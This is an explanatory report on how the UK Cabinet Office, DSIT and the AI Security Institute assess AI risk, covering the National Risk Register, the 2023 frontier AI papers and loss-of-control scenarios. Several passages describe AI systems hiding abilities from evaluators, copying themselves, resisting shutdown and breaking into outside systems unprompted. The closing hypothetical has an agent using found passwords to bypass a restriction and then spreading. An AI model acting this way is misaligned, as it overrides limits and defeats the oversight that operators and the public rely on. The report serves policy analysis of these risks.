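# The Cabinet Office Resilience Directorate, DSIT and the AI Security Institute on AI risk

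## How the UK assesses national risks, and who does it

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, runs the United Kingdom's standing assessment of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from floods and pandemics to armed attack. Since 2023 a separate part of government has studied frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That work fell to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The two sides shared the job of assessing AI's risks to the country from October 2023 to December 2026, and both were reorganised during that period. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its Resilience Directorate, the unit for long-term preparedness, into a new COBR Directorate. In July 2026 ministers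 announced the abolition of DSIT, with its functions going to other departments, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

### From a possible emergency to a score

The government assesses the most serious risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified. The public version is the National Risk Register (NRR), whose latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios in that edition. The public can therefore see the method and most of the scores, but not the full assessments behind them.

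Officials first look for candidate risks by consulting experts in the UK and devolved governments, scientists, and practitioners outside government. According to *Risk assessment methodology*, the Cabinet Office's account of how it compiled the 2023 register, the aim is a representative range of risks, not a complete list. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as a loss of power or a surge of patients, and planners can prepare for those whatever the cause. Officials drop candidates that nobody can assess. Under older guidance to departments, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, this could be because the description was too specific to work with or because there was too little evidence, an obvious difficulty for any risk that has no history.

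Each remaining risk is assigned to a lead government department. The UK Government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) publicly lists these departments and their duties. A lead department scans for new risks in its field, assesses them, tries to prevent them, prepares and tests plans, and leads the response and recovery in an emergency. Its secretary of state answers to Parliament for this work. The Cabinet Office chooses the lead, usually the department that already makes policy in the area. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. The lead can pass from one department to another during an emergency. For a major flood in England, the environment department leads the response, and in the 2023 list the department then responsible for housing and local government led the recovery.

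The owner next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials score this scenario. A score for "flooding" in general would mean little because most floods are small, while planning for the most extreme flood imaginable would mean spending money on something that will almost certainly never happen.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period, and the scale is steep:

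| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The top band begins as low as 25% because every risk in the NSRA is a fairly unlikely event. For accidents and natural hazards, owners use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of the event happening within five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism or cyber attack, the period is two years because those threats change faster. The Cabinet Office says assessors weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the three into a single percentage so that both kinds of risk fit on one chart. Assessors would therefore use different calculations and periods for an AI-assisted attack and an accident involving an AI system.

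Impact also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For the 2023 register, risk owners scored each dimension from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and officials combined these scores into one figure. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the result. Both likelihood and impact scores carry a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions in the analysis. A score based on weak evidence can appear on the chart, with lines around it to show the uncertainty.

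Panels of outside experts then challenge the owner's work. They look for gaps, uncertainties and inconsistent scoring, partly to counter groupthink. The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 describes eight standing panels, each with an independent chair (UK Government, 2025). According to a progress report to the Covid-19 Inquiry from the same month, five were meeting and the other three would be ready by early 2026 (UK Government, 2025).

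Finally, officials publish the NRR, declassifying what they can and withholding a small number of highly sensitive matters. In the 2023 register, they grouped some sensitive risks together and plotted only the average. That register drew on an NSRA completed the year before. Officials now update the NSRA several times a year, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on this continuous process.

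The pandemic entry shows how the steps fit together. "Disease X" is the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The health department owns the risk of infectious disease in England, and the devolved governments own it in their nations. In the 2026 register's reasonable worst-case scenario, half the population falls ill with symptoms, and demand on health and social care is higher for several years. Because the risk is non-malicious, assessors estimate its likelihood over five years. They put the chance at 5–25%, which scores 4, and score the impact at 5, which places disease X among the most serious risks in the register.

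The figure of one half is a planning assumption, and the government accepts that the real share could be higher or lower. A badly chosen scenario can still do damage. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), its report on the plan's first year, that the pandemic scenario before Covid-19 was based on influenza. The earlier process had identified a pandemic as a risk, scored it and given it an owner, but had prepared the country for the wrong disease. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

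### Acute and chronic risks

This whole system is for acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, are continuing challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life, usually over many years. Governments deal with chronic risks mainly by changing policy, and there is no single moment when a crisis team would take over.

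Chronic and acute risks interact. Climate change makes floods more frequent and more severe, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. Even so, officials took chronic risks out of the NSRA in 2022, and the 2023 register also left them out. Officials now assess chronic risks by a separate method in the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, where AI is one of 26 entries.

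Only risks labelled acute, rather than chronic, have a worst-case scenario and a place on the chart beside floods and power cuts. AI does not fit neatly into either category. The Cabinet Office wrote in its account of the 2023 method that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, AI could slowly erode trust in what people read online, which is a chronic problem, or help someone attack a hospital network, which would be an immediate emergency.

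### The Resilience Directorate and its successor

For about two decades a single Cabinet Office unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, handled both planning for emergencies and responding to them. In August 2022 the Cabinet Office split it in two. The Emergency Planning College, the government's emergency planning training centre, said at the time that the COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, would lead the response to acute emergencies. The other unit, then called the National Resilience Framework Team, would do the slower work of understanding risks, running the risk processes and preparing for the most serious risks.

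By December 2022 the UK Government had announced a Resilience Directorate for the long-term work, alongside its new Resilience Framework. The directorate was small for its remit. It had about 65 staff in five teams, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. One team dealt with national risks, and the others covered critical systems and sectors; training and exercising; legislation and capabilities; and strategy and planning. The directorate owned the Resilience Framework and drove its implementation, but other departments remained responsible for their own risks, such as the environment department for flooding and the energy department for power cuts.

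The Cabinet Office reunited its resilience and crisis management work in 2025. An MP later asked who would carry out the Resilience Action Plan now that the Resilience Directorate had gone. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, answered in January 2026 that the COBR Directorate was responsible for coordinating resilience, planning and crisis management. His answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2026), explained that the change put every phase of a crisis under one director, in keeping with plans for a smaller and more strategic Cabinet Office.

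One director can apply the lessons of a crisis directly to the next plan, but urgent work may crowd out preparation for things that have not happened yet. No public document shows whether it has. In July 2026 the chair of a House of Lords inquiry told ministers that several witnesses thought the UK's resilience systems emphasised response over preparedness (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Those witnesses were describing the whole system, so their criticism may have little to do with the merger.

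### DSIT, AISI and GO-Science

DSIT was created in 2023. As a full department under a secretary of state, it could make AI policy, propose legislation and own national risks. In the 2023 list, it led on disruption to telecommunications and space-based services, and shared responsibility for malicious attacks on space-based services with the Ministry of Defence. The departments for health and energy remained responsible for what happened inside hospitals and power stations, even where AI was the cause.

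AISI began in November 2023 as a research body within DSIT. Its staff study frontier AI and test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and their findings inform the rest of government. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model or order a company to withdraw one.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports scientific advice and foresight across government. It runs the expert panels jointly with the Cabinet Office, supports the scientific advisory group that meets in emergencies, and is building a capacity for red teaming, in which a group looks for flaws in a plan. Its role is to advise and challenge, and the 2023 list does not name it as the lead for any emergency.

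### A risk that runs through many others

Under the lead-department model, one department owns each risk so that the people with the relevant expertise are responsible for it, a minister told MPs in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The public list of owners covers 46 types of emergency. AI is not among them, though the government left out a few types on national security grounds. The list also predates AISI. In June 2026, its web version, the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), was still dated 18 August 2023.

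The list has two patterns that could apply if an AI system caused or worsened an emergency, though neither was written with AI in mind. For cyber attacks and major software failures that disrupt critical sectors, the lead department depends mostly on which sector is disrupted, rather than on the cause. By that logic, the Treasury would lead on an AI failure in the banks, and DSIT would have led on the same failure in the telephone network. For severe storms, the Met Office assesses the risk, the Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if the effects cut across sectors, and each department handles the effects on its own sectors. If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on whom to choose and coordinates the response in the meantime.

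These arrangements settle who acts once something has gone wrong, but responsibility for assessing risks beforehand is less clear. At every update of the NSRA, risk owners must now show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they own. The energy department must therefore consider how AI affects the risk of power cuts, and the health department how it affects the risk of pandemics. The requirement does not specify who combines these assessments, or who looks for dangers that no existing entry covers.

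The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole system at once, as Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. The government refused, arguing that the bodies responsible for a sector day to day have the contacts, expertise and tools, and that duplicating these at the centre would blur responsibility. As a compromise, the Cabinet Office now co-leads on each whole-system risk and has written internal plans for every catastrophic one, with indicative thresholds for taking charge of the response.

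Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended that settlement before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026. She argued that a separate emergency body would lack specialist knowledge of the emergencies it had to prepare for. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office director who gave evidence with her, added that people would treat resilience as somebody else's task if it sat outside the normal running of government. The committee was unconvinced. In *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, it found that plans still dealt with one emergency at a time and neglected those that cascade into each other. It asked for a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience (*Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026).

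Eagle's case for co-leadership is strong for a power cut or a flood, where there is clearly an expert department for the Cabinet Office to lead alongside. It is weaker for AI. DSIT and AISI had the expertise on the technology, but the knowledge of what might fail was spread across a dozen other departments. Co-leadership also helps only after someone has identified a whole-system risk and named its owner, and it is not obvious which department owns a risk that affects so many others.

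## The October 2023 papers and the first division of work, 2023–2024

The Cabinet Office first put AI into the National Risk Register on 3 August 2023, but gave it no scenario, likelihood or impact score. That edition assessed 89 acute threats and named four chronic risks: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime, and AI (Global Government Forum, *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*). AI had no score because officials had removed chronic risks from the NSRA, not because of a judgement about AI. They removed them during a two-year review, in which the Royal Academy of Engineering challenged their work, because emergency planners would find a narrower assessment easier to use (UK government, 2023).

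The entry on AI was short. Tech Monitor (2023) picked out two effects from it, more harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, and reported that the government linked them to its plans for a global summit on AI safety. Darren Jones, a Labour MP then in opposition, objected on the day of publication that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted the prime minister to set up a sub-committee on AI within the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers that deals with threats to the country. That would have put the tracking of AI risk at the centre of government, but ministers instead created a body in DSIT that autumn to track it.

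Jones had a point. The register had no scenario for an accident caused by an AI system, and it gave no estimate of how much more likely AI made the existing scenarios. But planners could still use its scenarios for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, including one that shut down the whole electricity transmission network, whether or not the attackers had help from AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, made a similar criticism to Jones's, giving accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of harms that could be acute. It welcomed the emphasis on a new "central risk function" for AI, which the government had proposed earlier that year.

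The Centre had also just worked out, with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, how government might examine AI risk. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged the UK "inadequately resilient" and proposed sorting risks by whether they arise while developers design, train and test a system, when people first use it, or as it spreads through society. A model might acquire a dangerous ability in training, for example, but cause harm only after a company had built it into a product. The NSRA starts instead with an emergency and its consequences. That may be late for a general-purpose model, which can have a flaw before anyone knows which hospital or bank will depend on it.

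To find such flaws, the paper called for developers to report more about their models to regulators, and for government to collect and analyse AI incidents systematically. It also called for measures of wider trends, such as job losses and the pace of AI research. It criticised government for having no long-term function for anticipating AI progress, and argued that rules for each sector would not be enough without central coordination. One unusually concrete proposal was that government should rule out autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions by themselves) in functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. The framework did not try to quantify or compare risks, so it could have informed the NSRA but not replaced it.

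### DSIT's account of the risks

The government published three papers in October 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park the following month. The main one, DSIT's *Frontier AI*, surveyed existing research. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, but DSIT said it represented neither their views nor government policy. The paper deliberately concentrated on evidence for risks and concluded that more research was needed.

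DSIT first described conditions that could make many different risks worse. Developers specify how a model learns rather than what it will do, so they cannot fully explain or predict its behaviour. Testers can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, and in 2023 they had no established testing standards. Companies were competing to release products quickly while much of any harm fell on society, so they had too little reason to invest in safety. Anyone scoring an AI risk the way floods are scored in the NSRA would have faced the same difficulties, with no long record of past events and no reliable test.

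DSIT's discussion of societal harms covered false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. It cited research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, finding that 30% of UK adults who go online were unsure whether what they read was true or did not consider the question. Many of these harms were already familiar, but DSIT expected AI to accelerate them. They resemble the Cabinet Office's chronic risks more than its acute ones.

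Misuse covered cyber attacks, disinformation, and biological and chemical weapons. DSIT was cautious about how much models added to the danger from weapons. Models could give tailored scientific instruction and help troubleshoot experiments, but the studies had not compared them properly with ordinary web search, so it was unclear how much they added. Practical laboratory work also remained a serious barrier. DSIT was more confident that the danger from cyber attacks would grow. Models were already saving skilled attackers time, for instance by helping write viruses that change to avoid detection, though they still gave many wrong or useless answers. DSIT did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

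The third category, loss of control, could happen in two ways. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or performs better, until taking them back becomes too costly or too risky. DSIT compared this with climate change, where many people can see a problem developing and still struggle to stop it. In the second, an AI system acts to reduce human control. DSIT reasoned that the system would need both a disposition to do this and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals its developers did not intend.

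DSIT saw early signs of capability in experiments on manipulation and hacking. No system could yet copy itself and survive independently online, although agents could perform some of the steps. Agents in 2023 often got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks. DSIT called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" that many experts thought very unlikely and many others took seriously.

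The Cabinet Office's division would put the two routes in different categories. Gradual dependence on AI is a chronic risk, but a system that escaped human control could cause an emergency within hours.

### Five versions of 2030

GO-Science wrote the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after desk research and discussions with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. GO-Science noted that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in AGI. It also thought the term AGI might be unhelpful, since a system that lagged behind people at some tasks could still be dangerous because of what it did well.

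GO-Science found too little evidence to rule out that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, though many experts thought this very unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off. The paper described three ways this might happen: an autonomous system might pursue a harmful goal, one company's model might come to underlie many key systems and then fail, or society might become irreversibly dependent on AI that it did not understand.

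GO-Science regarded numerical forecasting as a limited tool that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. It therefore wrote scenarios, built from five "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it, who can get access to it, and what limits its supply of computing power and data
- how well safety measures work
- how widely people use it, and for what
- how far countries cooperate

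More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed, along with government departments. GO-Science combined workshops with morphological analysis, in which analysts set out the possible values of each variable and look for combinations that could plausibly occur together. GO-Science produced five scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers have combined existing systems into highly autonomous agents | Accidents, severe cyber attacks on infrastructure, and terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons |
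| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies control narrower systems that automate much of the work in fields such as IT, accounting and transport | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash, although many users consider the systems technically safe |
| AI "Wild West" | Large companies, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states all supply moderately capable systems | Fraud, cloned voices and faces, stolen trade secrets, and authorities that cannot keep up |
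| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company sells a system that it calls AGI and that has cleared the agreed checks | Evaluators suspect that it may hide abilities during tests, and fear that it could improve itself |
| AI disappoints | Systems still make factual mistakes and struggle with tasks of many steps, so investors look elsewhere | Stagnant productivity, biased decisions, and less attention to the safety problems that remain |

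GO-Science wrote that "scenarios are not predictions". It left new government interventions out of all five scenarios because it wanted policymakers to test their own ideas against them. It also included no largely benign scenario.

A reasonable worst-case scenario in the NSRA is one event with a likelihood, an impact score and an owner, whereas each of these foresight scenarios describes a whole world and has no probability or owner. Foresight scenarios are better suited to a technology without a track record because nobody has to invent a probability, but they are also easier to ignore. The "knife edge" scenario ends with the question of how to prevent existential risks if society comes to depend on such a system, and GO-Science did not assign that question to anybody.

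Officials could have turned parts of the scenarios into NSRA entries. The first scenario contains at least two recognisable emergencies, a cyber attack on infrastructure and an attack with a biological weapon. The lead departments for those could have asked how much more likely or severe AI would make them. It would have been much harder to write an entry for the suspicion that a system conceals its abilities from evaluators, because that suspicion is a reason to distrust the evidence and no emergency has happened yet.

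### The short-term security assessment

The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, has no named author. It drew on intelligence assessments, research, expert opinion and public sources. It covered only about the next 18 months and excluded military uses. Its main judgement was that by 2025 generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

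The assessors judged digital risks, such as fraud, impersonation and cyber attacks, to be the most likely and most harmful in that period. They expected political and social risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025, and physical risks to rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. Less skilled attackers would gain abilities they had lacked. Terrorists might get help with propaganda and planning, but would still need physical supplies for a sophisticated attack. The assessors also thought it highly likely that governments would not fully know what private companies were developing.

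Unlike the GO-Science scenarios, Annex B attached probabilities to many of its judgements, using set phrases that each stood for a range. These ranges do not convert easily into the NSRA's scores. The assessors thought generative AI "unlikely" to automate hacking fully by 2025, which on their scale meant a chance of 25–35%. The NSRA gives any chance above 25% its highest likelihood score. Annex B's "remote chance" covered everything up to 5%, a range that the NSRA divides into three scores. An official who converted a judgement by its wording alone could have seriously misread it. Most of the judgements also concerned broad trends, so an NSRA team would still have needed to define an event and estimate its impact.

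Some of these judgements proved correct. DSIT expected rapid progress to continue for several years, and it did. Open models were still behind the leading commercial ones at the end of 2025, as forecast in Annex B. The "AI disappoints" scenario has not happened. In GO-Science's first scenario, open-source developers made the breakthrough in autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Capable agents arrived sooner and came from large companies, though GO-Science had never offered the scenario as a forecast.

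Annex B's main judgement is harder to assess because it extended only to 2025. It does not adequately describe the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems without a human attacker directing them. DSIT's discussion of systems with unintended goals describes them better.

### What AISI was for, and whom it told

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee on 2 November 2023 that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent body, AISI (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government had announced the Taskforce, a research team, that April with an initial £100 million. AISI took over the Taskforce's safety research and testing. DSIT kept the rest as policy work, which meant finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce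 to become an institute*).

The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Besides testing and research, its job was to help information move between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Early tests would cover four areas:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in hacking or biology
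- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

Ministers argued that a state body had to do some of this work because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge. They gave AISI no regulatory powers, and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. It depended on companies giving it access voluntarily. One of its tests might show that a model would add to an attacker's capability, but a national risk assessment would still require NSRA assessors to judge intent, vulnerability and impact.

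Ministers hoped the tests would serve as an early warning system. AISI's founding document listed policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public as possible recipients of information, and left AISI to decide what was appropriate to share. The only recipient within government that it named as an example was DSIT's new Central AI Risk Function. It did not name the Cabinet Office. It described the defence and national security community as a source of expertise for AISI's work, and said AISI might also offer technical support to "relevant parts of the UK government", which could include the Cabinet Office's risk assessors. Officials may well have had unpublished arrangements for passing findings on.

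### DSIT's risk function and register

The government had proposed a central function for AI in its March 2023 white paper on regulation. Regulators such as those for medicines or aviation would each handle AI in their own fields, so the central function was needed to look for risks that fell between their remits. Nearly all consultation respondents who addressed the idea supported it, and some wanted the work on risk to come first.

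In February 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) described a new team that DSIT had set up to monitor AI risks across the whole economy and evaluate how well government and regulators were dealing with them. Its members' backgrounds included data science, engineering, economics and law. AISI would supply "foundational insights". The team's main tool would be a cross-economy AI risk register, which DSIT intended as a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups. DSIT planned to consult selected experts on the register during 2024 to check that it covered the full range of risks. It was also considering a risk management framework like the one the US standards agency had published.

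DSIT had the staff for a larger role. Its AI policy teams and AISI together had more than 160 people by the end of 2023, up from about 20 working on AI that February, and it planned to exceed 270 during 2024. Most of them did not work on the register, but government was building its AI expertise in DSIT.

The consultation response left some doubt about whether the register already existed. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, settled this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), her reply to an MP who asked in September whether the new Labour government planned to introduce one. She said the department had set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and introduced the register the same year. The register identified individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helped government track them and reduce their likelihood and impact.

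In December 2024, a member of the House of Lords asked much the same question that Clark had answered. Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated Clark's account for the government and added that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. Neither minister mentioned the results of the consultation planned for that year. DSIT had not published the register either, despite the promise that outside groups would be able to use it.

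The Cabinet Office has no stated role in the response's description of the risk function or the register. It appears in the response mainly as the department helping the public sector to adopt AI. Every department was to have a lead minister for AI, and a new group of ministers would coordinate AI policy across government. Either arrangement could have connected the Cabinet Office with DSIT's work. DSIT also said that its risk team would draw on expertise from across government. None of this established that an entry in DSIT's register would lead to a new or revised entry in the NSRA.

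The Cabinet Office instead approached AI through the departments responsible for acute risks. In an update on its resilience work, the UK government reported that it had worked with lead departments on preventing emergencies, including those that AI could make worse. DSIT recorded AI risks in its own register. By February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister had referred an MP to both the national documents and DSIT's register (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

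Clark's reference to likelihood and impact suggests that DSIT thought about risks in broadly the same terms as the NSRA. She did not explain whether DSIT used the same scales, time periods or worst-case scenarios. If these differed, the Cabinet Office would have had to reassess a risk from DSIT's register before comparing it with a flood or a pandemic.

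## AI in the national registers and in DSIT's own register, January 2025 to July 2026

By early 2026 the government had two separate records of AI risk. The Cabinet Office covered AI in the NRR and the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), mostly as something that made other risks worse. In its own unpublished register, DSIT kept scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The split became visible gradually, through publications and answers to MPs.

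### AI as a chronic risk

On 16 January 2025 the UK Government published its first new edition of the National Risk Register (NRR) in 17 months. None of its 89 acute risks was an AI scenario. A short passage on AI gave the same examples as the 2023 edition, misinformation and competitiveness. Officials listed eleven main changes since 2023, including updated scenarios for cyber attacks on healthcare and transport, but attributed none of them to AI.

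That edition did name AI among 26 chronic risks from a new analysis that was still classified. The government argued that chronic risks needed their own method because they are systemic and long-lasting, which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less useful. Officials from the Cabinet Office and GO-Science instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect each other.

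The public version, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, followed in July. It contains 25 assessments and omits one, on end-to-end encryption, which officials were still reviewing. The AI entry concentrates on frontier models and attributes their progress to breakthroughs in machine learning, more computing power and very large datasets. The harms it describes include biased decisions by AI systems, attackers corrupting a model's training data, and misuse for fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material. Officials also thought that AI could displace workers and so reduce income tax receipts, and that an arms race could develop in the longer term, making international agreement on misuse harder. A diagram links AI to the acute risks of cyber attacks and of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

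The entry does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The omission is surprising because GO-Science helped to produce the analysis and had considered autonomous systems with harmful goals in its 2023 paper on frontier AI. The entry cites that paper, but only for what AI systems can do.

The entry also does not name a responsible department, so readers cannot tell which secretary of state would answer to Parliament for AI risk. Its examples of mitigation are AISI, an NHS laboratory for AI, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between universities, intelligence agencies and industry that the government announced in 2024. Officials cautioned that the examples in the CRA might not represent current policy.

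### How AI enters the assessment of other risks

The Cabinet Office connects its chronic and acute assessments by requiring the owner of each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks affect it. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government made the CRA the reference for that work.

For a cyber attack on a water company, for example, the risk owner might ask whether AI lets less skilled people carry out the attack. If so, the estimate of attackers' capability should rise, and so should the estimated likelihood of an attack. The risk owner might also ask whether the company has given AI tools access to its control systems, since that could make the company more vulnerable. A department that understands water supply is better placed to answer these questions than a central AI team.

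But the rule does not cover emergencies missing from the list. Owners also start from a CRA entry that omits loss of control and describes AI as it was in mid-2025. The government has promised only that it will produce a new CRA before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029, and AI will have changed greatly by then.

In *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) told an MP in March that officials also encourage policymakers to look for linked and compound risks at each update. That might reveal an AI failure that affected several sectors at once. But it is weaker than the rule on chronic risks, because Jarvis described encouragement, not a requirement.

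### The new digital risks of July 2026

In opposition, Darren Jones had complained that the 2023 register barely mentioned AI. He presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as chief secretary to the prime minister. He said in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office announced seven new risks. Three were cyber attacks, which it presented in the context of a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI.

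The scenarios for the main digital additions appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026).

| New risk | Reasonable worst case | Chance | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers steal data from one or more shared data centres; recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring information could take years | 5–25% | Moderate |
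| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems; recovery could take several months | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on policing | Police lose access to intelligence and investigations are compromised; the worst effects last days, and disruption could last months | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Digital resilience failure | Communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems shut down | 5–25%, with uncertainty from 1% to over 25% | Significant, with uncertainty from moderate to catastrophic |

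Events rated "moderate" could kill as many as 200 people. The new entry for digital resilience failure, which covers accidents, draws on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The entry is in the same square of the government's chart as severe space weather and outbreaks of emerging infectious disease. Officials also added a separate risk of disruption to data infrastructure without a cyber attack.

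These scenarios are useful for AI because planners can apply them whether or not AI is the cause. A hospital that loses its records faces much the same immediate problem whether the cause is a criminal, a criminal's AI agent or a bad software update. The new risk of interference in democratic processes is similar. It includes a worsening online information space, so it could cover some of the AI misinformation that earlier editions mentioned only as part of a chronic risk.

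The guide still classes AI itself as a chronic risk. Neither the guide nor the Cabinet Office's announcement mentions a standalone AI scenario, although there would have been good reason to highlight one in both. The 2026 register therefore very probably has no entry for loss of control.

### AISI's narrower remit

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name and narrowed its remit. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people to develop weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit crimes. It would no longer focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been one of its early testing areas.

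The change left a gap between the two tracks. Five months later, officials gave bias a prominent place in the CRA's AI entry and listed AISI first among the examples of mitigation. Other bodies, including the equality and data protection regulators, can deal with bias, but the entry does not assign it to them.

Loss of control stayed within AISI's remit. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published that December, lists autonomous behaviour among the areas the institute had tested over two years, along with cyber security, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and AI's influence on people. That work gave the government evidence about the abilities a system would need to escape control. Studying loss of control also fits AISI's new name, because an AI agent that evades its operators is a security problem even if nobody told it to.

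### What ministers told MPs

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios in the next NRR. Jarvis replied, without saying yes or no, that officials kept all the scenarios under review, that the 2025 register and the CRA dealt with AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT's AI risk register covered the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios.

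The answer indicates that DSIT had evidently described the risk in some form, which weakens one possible objection to an NRR entry, that the risk is too vague to describe. Jarvis did not reveal the scenarios, their likelihood or who would respond to them, and the public cannot look them up. He also did not say whether the Cabinet Office had considered the scenarios for the NSRA, which might contain classified material on the subject.

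DSIT answered two related questions on 5 March. One asked how the department defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, gave no definition. He wrote that many experts took the possibility seriously and that AISI was studying both the abilities that could help AI evade human control and the tendency of models to act against their operators' aims. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals.

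The other question was what assessment DSIT had made of the risks of advanced AI across government. Narayan referred to the National Security Strategy and AISI's work, but not to the AI risk register that Jarvis had cited eight days earlier. Written answers are often brief and evasive, so the omission does not show that DSIT had neglected the register. A shared definition may also exist in an unpublished document. Without one, officials could easily misunderstand each other, because one department might mean a system that escapes its operators while another means gradual dependence on AI.

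### An illustrative entry for loss of control

Suppose a technology company uses an AI agent to maintain the computer systems of several hundred organisations. During a routine task, the agent uses passwords it has found to get around a restriction, then copies itself to outside servers. The company shuts down the original, but the copies go on changing any systems they can reach. Hospitals, banks and councils have to disconnect their networks and rebuild them over several weeks. No official has published a scenario like this, and the figures that follow are hypothetical.

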